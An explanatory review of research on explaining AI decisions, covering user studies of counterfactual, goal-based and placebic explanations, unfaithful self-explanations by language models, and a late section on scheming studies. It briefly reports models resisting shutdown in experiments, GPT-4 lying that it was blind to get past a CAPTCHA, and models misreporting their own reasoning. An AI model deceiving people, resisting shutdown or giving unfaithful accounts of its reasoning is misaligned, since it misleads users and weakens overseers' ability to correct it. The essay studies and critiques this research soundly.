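These two accounts are hard to separate because a cause that holds in many circumstances usually helps with new cases too. The best test would use exceptions. Suppose a taxi makes a detour to collect an umbrella that a passenger left in a shop. It would have reached the shop by any open road, so the goal is robust, but knowing it is almost no help in predicting future trips. Suppose instead that the taxi stops because low sun dazzles its camera. A cloud or a tall van would have prevented this, so the cause is fragile, but the passenger can expect the same on other sunny evenings. If people want robust causes, they should find the umbrella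 explanation more satisfying, but if they want help with new cases, they should prefer the sun explanation, even though it is mechanistic.

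## Do the explanations people like help them predict and rely on the machine?

The explanation people like best is seldom the one that helps them most in studies that measure performance as well as opinion. Celar and Byrne's participants, for example, found counterfactuals more helpful than the other kind of explanation they saw, but predicted the apps' decisions equally well after both. Some explanations do improve performance, usually by giving people information they lacked. Hardly any of these experiments tested a plain statement of purpose.

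### Counterfactuals that give a range

A counterfactual usually gives a single value for each thing that would have to change, as in "if the living area had been 90 square metres, the AI would have valued this house at €50,000 less". An *interval counterfactual* gives a range instead, such as 85 to 95 square metres. Only the range lets a reader tell that 92 square metres would have had the same effect.

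*Improving understanding and trust in AI* compares the two in an experiment with 236 people, who estimated Dutch house prices with help from a model. Each person received one kind of explanation throughout: interval counterfactuals, single-value counterfactuals, feature importance scores, or nothing. The experiment had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, people saw the details, the AI's estimate and the explanation, then estimated the true price.
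2. For 20 more, they saw only the details, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would say.
3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. More accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card.

| Compared with no explanation | Better price estimates with the AI's figure in view | Better predictions of the AI | Chose the AI more often |
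|---|---|---|---|
| Interval counterfactuals | Yes (p < .05) | No | Yes (p < .01) |
| Single-value counterfactuals | Not significantly (p = .079) | No | No |
| Feature importance scores | Not significantly (p = .163) | No | No |

Only intervals did significantly better than no explanation, both on people's price estimates, which the researchers took as a measure of understanding, and on whether people chose the AI, which they took as trust shown in behaviour. This doesn't show that intervals are better than single values, because the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. Intervals reduced people's errors by .164 on the study's standardised scale, and single values by .123.

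It is also doubtful that the first stage measured understanding, because the AI's estimate was on the screen and people could improve their own simply by moving closer to it. In the second stage, people had to predict the AI's estimate, and no explanation helped. Even the intervals, then, did not improve prediction accuracy as defined here.

Choosing the AI in the third stage was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the AI's accuracy never varied, so the experiment can't show whether readers of interval counterfactuals would have noticed a worse AI and stopped using it. Those readers were more willing to choose the AI, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. Participants then chose the AI more than half the time, whether or not they saw explanations.

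### Working out a program's goal

A different test is whether an explanation lets people infer what a program is trying to achieve. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran this test with 100 people and the video game Ms. Pac-Man. (XRL is explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to explain programs that learn from rewards.) They trained four programs, each with a different goal:

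- eat dots
- eat energy pills, then the ghosts that the pills make edible
- survive
- lose a life as quickly as possible

Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of what one program was doing, then picked that program's goal from four options. Each person answered four questions for each type of explanation. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | How well people felt it helped them understand (1 to 5) |
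|---|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map of what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The video worked best, although it gave no reasons. People could watch what the program did and infer its goal. The video was most successful for the program that hunted ghosts (69.3%) and least successful for the one that ate dots (40.5%), which people often mistook for the ghost hunter.

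The reward forecast is closer to a teleological explanation, but its result depends heavily on one goal. People recognised the program whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one whose forecast included negative rewards. They averaged about 30% for the other three goals, not much better than guessing.

With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. When the program was trying to lose a life, people thought it was eating dots in 37 of 100 answers. When it was eating dots, they most often thought it was after energy pills and ghosts. Towers and colleagues argue that a saliency map helps only if the parts of the picture that people think matter for a goal are the parts the network uses for it. Someone who sees highlighted dots will naturally assume that the program is trying to eat them, but the network may be using those pixels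 for something else.

If everyone had guessed at random, the most popular answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The map clearly didn't help people, but the evidence that it misled them is weaker and comes mainly from the program whose goal was to lose a life.

People were poor judges of what had helped them. They felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, although they got about half as many answers right with it. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on it, they were right only 20.8% of the time. They gave the reward forecast the lowest ratings, even though it led to the second most accurate answers.

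### Expected rewards and imagined outcomes

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) came closest to comparing goal-based with counterfactual explanations on both performance and opinion. The researchers trained three programs to drive on a simulated highway. All three earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, but the rewards were weighted differently for each program. Participants watched four scenes of each program driving and judged which of two rewards had more weight.

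One group saw *reward decomposition*, a bar chart of the rewards that the program expected from an action. The program scores each action by adding these expected rewards together and picks the highest total. With invented numbers:

| Action | From changing lanes | From speed | From the right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Stay in lane | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

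The bars show that the program changes lanes to get the lane-changing reward, even though it loses most of the reward for keeping right. This explanation is nearly teleological, but it also describes the program's inner workings, because the program uses the numbers shown in the bars to choose.

A second group saw a counterfactual video, in which a red rectangle showed where the car would have gone if the program had taken its second-best action. A third group saw both the bars and the video, and a fourth saw only clips of the car driving. In another experiment, each participant saw the bars for one program, the counterfactual video for another, and both for a third.

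| Explanation | Correct (115 people) | Satisfaction, same people (1 to 7) | Correct (49 people, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | 5.40 | Not included |
| Counterfactual video | 42% | 4.90 | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 5.29 | 63% |

The reward bars and the counterfactual video helped people about equally, and the combination helped significantly more than either alone. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. If anything, people were most satisfied with the plain clips, which helped them least. In the second experiment, 57% of participants ranked the counterfactual video first. Participants got the most answers right with the combination, but 53% ranked it last, and one participant called it "too confusing for me".

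The sample question in Amitai and colleagues' survey names two rewards, so a guess would be right half the time. Unless the survey offered a third option, only the combination of the bars and the counterfactual video did better than guessing, though Amitai and colleagues describe each as better than guessing on its own.

Other experiments also support showing people the rewards a program expects. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested bars showing these rewards with 127 people on a highway game and 159 on Pac-Man. In both games, people identified the programs' priorities better with the bars than with video summaries alone, but they were no more satisfied or confident. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested 124 people on a simple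 strategy game. Participants understood the program significantly better than a control group only when they saw reward bars and saliency maps together.

Septon and colleagues point out that their test may have favored reward bars, since a chart of what a program expects to gain almost answers a question about its priorities. A plain statement of the program's purpose would answer it completely. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that telling people the goal makes it pointless to test whether they can predict it. Researchers who want to test teleological explanations need to ask about something else, such as what the program will do in a new situation.

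### Explanations with no information

Placebic explanations look like reasons but contain no new information. The idea comes from 1978 experiments by Langer and colleagues, in which people accepted uninformative excuses when the inconvenience to them was small.

In Shymanski and colleagues' Social Security experiment, people learned more from informative explanations (which the researchers call "actionable") than from placebic ones, but were equally satisfied with the AI agent. For a couple with short lifespans, the placebic explanation was that the best filing ages would get them the most money over their lifetimes, and that their benefits, ages and lifespans all mattered. The informative one was that, because their lifespans were short, they should file early to collect payments for more years.

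Both explanations mention a purpose, but the informative one goes beyond the overall goal to a smaller one (more years of payments) and connects it to a fact about the couple. Someone can apply that connection to the next couple.

People given informative explanations did clearly better than people given placebic ones (p = .0025). Their advantage over people given no explanation was less certain. Their errors were not significantly smaller (p = .073), but they earned significantly larger bonuses (p = .036), which fell by a quarter of the maximum for each year of error. Placebic explanations were no better than none. The researchers compared those two groups and found that their average errors were within half a year of each other.

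A similar statistical test showed that the two groups given explanations differed in their satisfaction with the agent by less than half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result was barely significant (p = .048). For ratings of how much the explanations had helped, the researchers could establish neither a difference nor equivalence, so people may have had some sense of which explanations were empty. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with the number of errors people made on the test (−.07).

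This experiment measured learning rather than appropriate reliance. The agent's answers were always right and people took the test without it, so they never had to decide whether to believe it. An empty explanation could do more harm when people do have to decide. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Pias and colleagues in which people were considerably more likely to agree with an AI classifier when given placebic explanations than when given none.

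### The Georgia Tech comparison

An earlier study from the Georgia Institute of Technology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022), compared more kinds of explanation. The researchers gave 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and decisions. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, including the ones that supported wrong answers.

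Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The counterfactual explanation gave the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change for that answer to be the best. The "plain language" explanation was a sentence citing the most relevant fact in the story, which makes it mechanistic. Afterwards, participants rated the explanations on 30 statements, with a maximum total of 210, and filled in a separate questionnaire about trust.

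| Explanation | Average rating | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Plain language | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature importance scores | 167 | 61.8 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

People rated only counterfactual explanations significantly higher than no explanation. But the kind of explanation had no significant effect on trust, the number of correct answers, or how often people accepted the agent's right or wrong suggestions. With about 36 people in each group, the study could easily have missed small effects, but a large benefit would probably have shown up.

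The ratings seem too high. People who received no explanations still rated the explanations 158 out of 210, higher than people rated the tables of probabilities, so at least part of the score must reflect what people thought of the agent or the task.

Silva and colleagues also found that people who rated the explanations more highly trusted the agent more (a correlation of .56) and answered slightly more questions correctly (.15). The evidence doesn't support their conclusion that explainability improves performance. A correlation of .15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in scores, and it may have arisen because people who found the questions easy also found the explanations easy to follow. The researchers assigned the kind of explanation at random, and it made no detectable difference to accuracy.

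### What an explanation is worth to a decision

These studies use different tasks and scores, so it is hard to tell whether a given improvement is large. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a common measure of an explanation's value, which is how much it improves people's decisions. To calculate it, researchers must specify the possible actions, the possible states of the world, and a score for each combination of the two.

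One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, here 0.5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sign on the scan divides 100 patients into 50 at high risk, of whom 35 have the disease, and 50 at low risk, of whom 5 have it. Doctors see the scans and an AI's prediction, but they often overlook the sign. Without an explanation, they biopsy 30 high-risk and 10 low-risk patients and find 21 + 1 = 22 cases. Each case found scores 1 point and each patient left alone scores 0.5, so the total is 22 + 60 × 0.5 = 52.

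| Who has a biopsy | Biopsies | Cases found | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Doctors' choice without an explanation | 40 | 22 | 52 |
| Doctors' choice with explanation A | 40 | 28 | 58 |
| Doctors' choice with explanation B | 70 | 31 | 46 |
| Every high-risk patient | 50 | 35 | 60 |

Explanation A points out the sign, so doctors choose 40 high-risk patients and no low-risk ones. Explanation B is a vivid account of the disease, which persuades them to do biopsies on 40 high-risk and 30 low-risk patients. Guo and colleagues distinguish three values:

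- **Theoretic value:** the best score anyone could get from the available information, minus the best score without it. Here it is 60 − 50 = 10 points.
- **Human-complementary value:** the best possible score, minus the best score an ideal decision-maker could get by seeing only what people chose without the explanation. An ideal decision-maker would simply copy these doctors, so it is 60 − 52 = 8 points.
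- **Behavioural value:** people's score with the explanation, minus their score without it. It is 58 − 52 = 6 points for explanation A and 46 − 52 = −6 for explanation B.

Explanation A achieves 6 of the 8 available points. Explanation B is worse than no explanation, no matter how satisfying the doctors find it, because the calculation doesn't include satisfaction.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from any explanation. A program computes the explanation from the case and its own prediction, and an ideal decision-maker already has both and uses them perfectly. Explanations are useful only because people overlook things or draw the wrong conclusions, so designers should find out what people miss before choosing what to explain.

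Guo and colleagues applied their measure to two earlier experiments and got very different results. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they were bad at. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights contain no information about a review, so people may have done better because they followed the AI more often. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points, probably because they contained little that people hadn't already worked out from the review.

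Explanations usually seem to have small effects. Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve decision quality.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

A questionnaire about trust can't show whether people rely on a machine at the right times. For example, Winikoff's finding that people trusted a robot more after short contrastive answers is based on questionnaire statements such as "I am confident in the autonomous system". To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to include some wrong advice and record what people do with it.

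Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants predicted whether someone earned above a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. They all saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a language model whose predictions were right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw a written explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

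The explanations led people to follow the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. People's accuracy did not change significantly (p = .44). Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

A rise in appropriate reliance can also be misleading. Suppose a machine is right in 80 of 100 cases, and someone accepts its advice 70% of the time without being able to tell good advice from bad. She responds appropriately in 62 cases, by accepting 56 correct answers and rejecting 6 incorrect ones. If an explanation makes her accept 80% of the advice, still without telling good from bad, the figure rises to 68 (64 + 4), even though she is no better at spotting mistakes and now rejects fewer of them.

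*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice from each type of data. But their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice (p = .387), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

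Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered difficult questions in three steps. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, while their confidence rose over the three steps. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most of them would have been right more often if they had accepted more of its answers.

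Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 studies suggests that appropriate reliance is hard to improve by any method. Interventions improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Not all the interventions were explanations, and the count ignores study size, but the results give designers little reason to assume that an explanation will help.

### Purposes, trust and reliance

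No study seems to have tested whether teleological explanations improve appropriate reliance, and the evidence on trust is indirect. The driving experiment by Gyevnar and colleagues did not measure how much people trusted the car, and the explanations in their test of CEMA mixed purposes with mechanisms. In Winikoff's experiment, the answers that included goals were also much longer than the others.

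A driving simulator would allow a direct test. Passengers would ride in a car that usually drives well but sometimes makes a mistake, and they could take over by pressing a brake pedal. Some would hear the purpose of each action, others the cause, and others no explanation. Researchers would count how often passengers braked when they needed to and how often they braked unnecessarily.

The result would probably depend on the mistake. If the car fails to notice a cyclist, "I'm driving on to get you to the station" gives the passenger no warning, while "I'm driving on because the road is clear" gives her a claim she can check through the windscreen. If the car instead has the wrong destination, she would notice the error at once from "I'm turning left to get to the airport" but not from "I'm turning left because the lane is free."

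## Can a satisfying explanation of an AI decision be false?

A passenger whose car says "I'm driving on because the road is clear" can check that the road is clear, but not that this is why the car drove on. She might find the explanation satisfying even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misreports what produced the decision. Language models can explain their own answers fluently, but researchers have found many unfaithful explanations, which people have been poor at spotting.

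### Testing a purpose, a cause and a counterfactual

Anyone who can rerun a machine under changed conditions can test all three kinds of explanation. Suppose engineers put the car that stopped at the crossing into a simulator:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It stopped to let the pedestrians cross. | Change the circumstances and see whether the car still serves that goal. | It drives past people waiting on the kerb. |
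| It stopped because its software classed two shapes as pedestrians. | Block that classification and leave everything else alone. | It stops anyway. |
| Had there been no pedestrians, it would not have stopped. | Remove the pedestrians and run the scene again. | It stops anyway. |

Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to test, because they specify which inputs to change and what decision should result. The search method of Wachter and colleagues runs the model on the changed inputs before reporting a counterfactual, so the ones it reports have already passed this test.

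Engineers can test a mechanistic explanation only if they have access to the part it names. To test whether a pedestrian detector made a car stop, for example, they would have to switch the detector off and also remove backup causes, such as a light about to turn red, that could stop the car anyway.

An explanation that cites a purpose can fit an AI's behaviour and still be false, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. A self-driving car whose goal is to let people cross and one whose goal is to avoid hitting them will both stop for someone on the crossing. If the person is waiting on the kerb, out of the car's path, only the first goal is a reason to stop. It also matters whose purpose the explanation cites, because the engineers can have a goal that nothing in the software represents.

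### Language models explaining their own answers

When a user asks a language model to explain an answer, it generates the explanation piece by piece, just as it generated the answer. Nothing guarantees that the explanation describes how the model produced the answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is a good way to explain addition, but the model hadn't used it. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

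*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects similar failures in chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. For example, Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, but their written reasoning never mentioned the position. Such tricks work less often on newer models, so researchers have looked for tests that don't depend on tricking the model.

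One such test uses counterfactuals. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make predictions, such as whether someone of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model to edit the case so that its prediction would change, and gave it the edited case in a new conversation. On the income data, the prediction changed 97% of the time on average, but the models often made far bigger edits than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house the data allowed.

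The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision. On the income data, only 36% of these counterfactuals were true. So the models tended to give either true counterfactuals that revealed little or informative ones that were usually false. People may still find the small changes more satisfying, because small changes usually look more realistic than large ones, and Domnich and colleagues found that people are more satisfied with changes they could realistically make.

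Stated principles can fail in a similar way. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle applied equally to both versions, so it can't have been the whole reason. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. But each model answered each version only once, so chance could have caused a reversal.

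Repeating each version many times solves that problem. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one AI model investigates another's odd behaviour by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. When Gemma-3-27B explained a short program, it misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range but didn't match what the code did. After the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The explanation that the names caused the error is therefore well tested, though the test doesn't show what happened inside the network. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars, so a developer could test many explanations before showing them to users.

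### When asking for reasons changes the decision

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three language models answer a survey about affordable housing as if they were American residents with a given political party and housing situation. For the same profiles and questions, the models gave only a choice, a choice followed by a short explanation, or an explanation followed by a choice. The table shows how often choices differed from those the model made without explaining itself:

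| Model | Explanation after the choice | Explanation before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

Some of these differences would have occurred anyway, because the models' answers were partly random and each run was separate. The middle column gives a rough estimate of how many, because in those runs the model chose before it wrote its explanation. By that estimate, explaining first added about 34 percentage points of disagreement for Gemma and 17 for Qwen, but only 9 for Phi.

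When a model gives its explanation before it chooses, the explanation becomes part of the text from which it generates the choice, so it may help cause that choice. But the model might have chosen differently if nobody had asked for reasons. A planner who wants to know why a model opposed a housing project can't find out by rerunning the survey with explanations first, because the model may no longer oppose it.

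### Explanations that predict well without being faithful

For all these failures, models' explanations of themselves do contain useful information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues had other AI models predict how 18 language models would answer a slightly different case, first without the original explanation and then with it. They scored the explanations by how much of the possible improvement they delivered:

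(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the share of correct predictions from 80% to 86%, it gains 6 of a possible 20 points, a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. However, 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6%, and most with predicting diabetes, where it was 43%.

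The researchers treat this score as a measure of faithfulness, but it can't detect every false explanation. For example, Claude's schoolbook account of addition would score very well, because anyone who follows it gets the same sums as the model. A low score is more informative, since an explanation that leads to wrong predictions must be false or incomplete.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has special knowledge of itself. In the experiment by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, a model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and each model learned to predict the other's behaviour just as well as its own. The results are compatible, since the first experiment tested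 written explanations, mostly from larger models, and the second tested trained yes-or-no predictions. Even the positive result is small, so an outsider who saw the same question and answer could have supplied most of what a model's explanation reveals.

Looking inside the network does not guarantee a better explanation. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools helped the agent predict the effect of an edit better than reading the conversation did. They usually picked up both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other. One tool indicated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

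### Whether people notice

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's written reasoning matter. They showed 80 people with university degrees the reasoning for simple maths problems, with one sentence marked. Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different at that point. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

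The test was harsh, though. In one problem, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence had given that distance, but removing it made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the question. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Anyone who chose the earlier sentence with the distance made a sensible guess about where the information came from, but the guess was wrong. The experiment shows that people can't foresee what a model's next sentence depends on, but not that they misunderstand everything about its reasoning.

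People may even prefer an explanation that has no connection with the model's reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people difficult science and maths problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Four of the five groups also saw some kind of explanation, and said for each problem whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer:

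| Explanation | Found it helpful | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not asked | 54.2% |
| R1's own written reasoning | 56.5% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 64.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 72.4% | 46.9% |
| An argument for the answer | 83.0% | 58.0% |

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered. Yet people rated these arguments highest for showing how R1 had worked, so they weren't judging an explanation by its connection to the decision. This doesn't prove that they preferred a false explanation to a true one, because R1's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer either. The differences in how many wrong answers people accepted are less certain, because each group had only 25 people.

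People also showed false confidence when predicting a model's behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of a question. When they could read its explanation of the original answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth count the accuracy gain as an improvement, but with about 700 predictions in each condition, a difference that small could easily be chance.

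An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. As *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model may accurately report the bad reasoning that led to its mistake. That would help a user who can recognise bad reasoning. The paper cites two other studies from 2026 in which people often found models' explanations of wrong answers persuasive.

### True details that mislead

An explanation can also mislead people without containing a false statement. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a deliberately unfair model to predict who would pass the US bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. It predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. The model was right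 93.7% of the time, which is worse but sounds impressive without that comparison.

The researchers divided 83 people into three groups. The first saw only each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. The second also saw figures on the model's accuracy, and the third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's results and details of similar past candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

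People who saw all the information were more satisfied with the explanation than the other two groups (34.2 compared with 26.4) and trusted the model more than those who saw the least (25.3 compared with 16.8). They also agreed with the model more often (82.6% of cases compared with 69.5%). Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least information raised concerns about race or gender, a higher proportion than in the other groups.

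Changing a candidate's race or sex and running this model again would have exposed it immediately, whereas checking each statement would not have. Users who can make such changes themselves therefore have some protection against explanations that leave out the important fact.

### Whether a model can have purposes at all

Some researchers object to explaining a language model's behavior by its goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined studies of "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. They argue that these studies often describe models as wanting, understanding or pretending when the evidence supports a simpler explanation.

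They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers took it as a new phrase, but they had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that his trainers had unconsciously prompted his signs.

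Summerfield and colleagues want better comparisons in experiments on whether AI models scheme, though they don't deny that models could. Some experimenters tell a model to finish a task at all costs, then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as often, the conflicting instructions would explain the behaviour without any desire to survive.

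In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) criticise the opposite mistake of arguing that a model has no beliefs or goals because it is "just predicting the next token" (a short piece of text). They say this argument works only if accepting the mechanistic explanation means rejecting the mental one, and if the mechanistic explanation is the better of the two. But people explain the same human action both by brain activity and by what the person wanted. Next-token prediction is also compatible with whatever a model writes, so it hardly helps anyone predict what the model will do, whereas attributing a belief or an ability to the model does help. The philosophers think it can be reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in an undemanding sense that does not imply consciousness.

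The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that evidence can overturn a claim that a system has a mental state, and Summerfield and colleagues, who criticize research on AI scheming, accept that mental terms may be reasonable when they describe how a system functions. But Grzankowski and colleagues would take apparent goals at face value until there is a reason not to, while Summerfield and colleagues would rule out simpler explanations first.

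The stricter approach seems better for explaining a single decision. People can always find a goal that fits a decision they have already seen, but the goal explains something only if it also fits decisions nobody has seen yet. GPT-5.2's principle of not taking active measures fitted the first dilemma but not the second. The philosophers' argument doesn't change this, because the principle failed to fit the model's behaviour, whether or not a mechanism exists.

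Asking the model doesn't settle whether an explanation is true either. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that models described their internal states differently when researchers reworded the situation, even though those states, measured by how the models functioned, had not changed.

### Purposes and blame

Gyevnar and colleagues warn that describing a machine in human terms can draw attention away from its designers, and a well-known story about GPT-4 shows how. In the usual version, the model hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and also did the browsing, because the model couldn't. Saying that GPT-4 hired someone to get past the puzzle attributes a purpose to the model and leaves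 out the researcher who supplied much of the plan.

There is some experimental evidence that such descriptions affect how people assign responsibility. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an AI system as either a tool or an agent, and the description changed how people divided credit and responsibility for a picture. But they asked about an artwork rather than an accident, and varied the description of the whole system rather than the explanation of one decision.

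A closer test would describe a crash in which a driverless taxi failed to slow down for a cyclist, and give people one of these explanations:

- The taxi kept its speed to arrive on time.
- The taxi kept its speed because its software gave punctuality too much weight.
- The company set the taxi to keep its speed so that passengers would arrive on time.

All three explanations could be true of the same crash. If people blamed the company less after the first than after the second, that would support the warning. The third also gives a purpose, but the purpose is the company's, so it might well increase the blame on the company. If it did, people could keep explaining machines by their purposes and avoid shifting blame by saying whose purpose it was.
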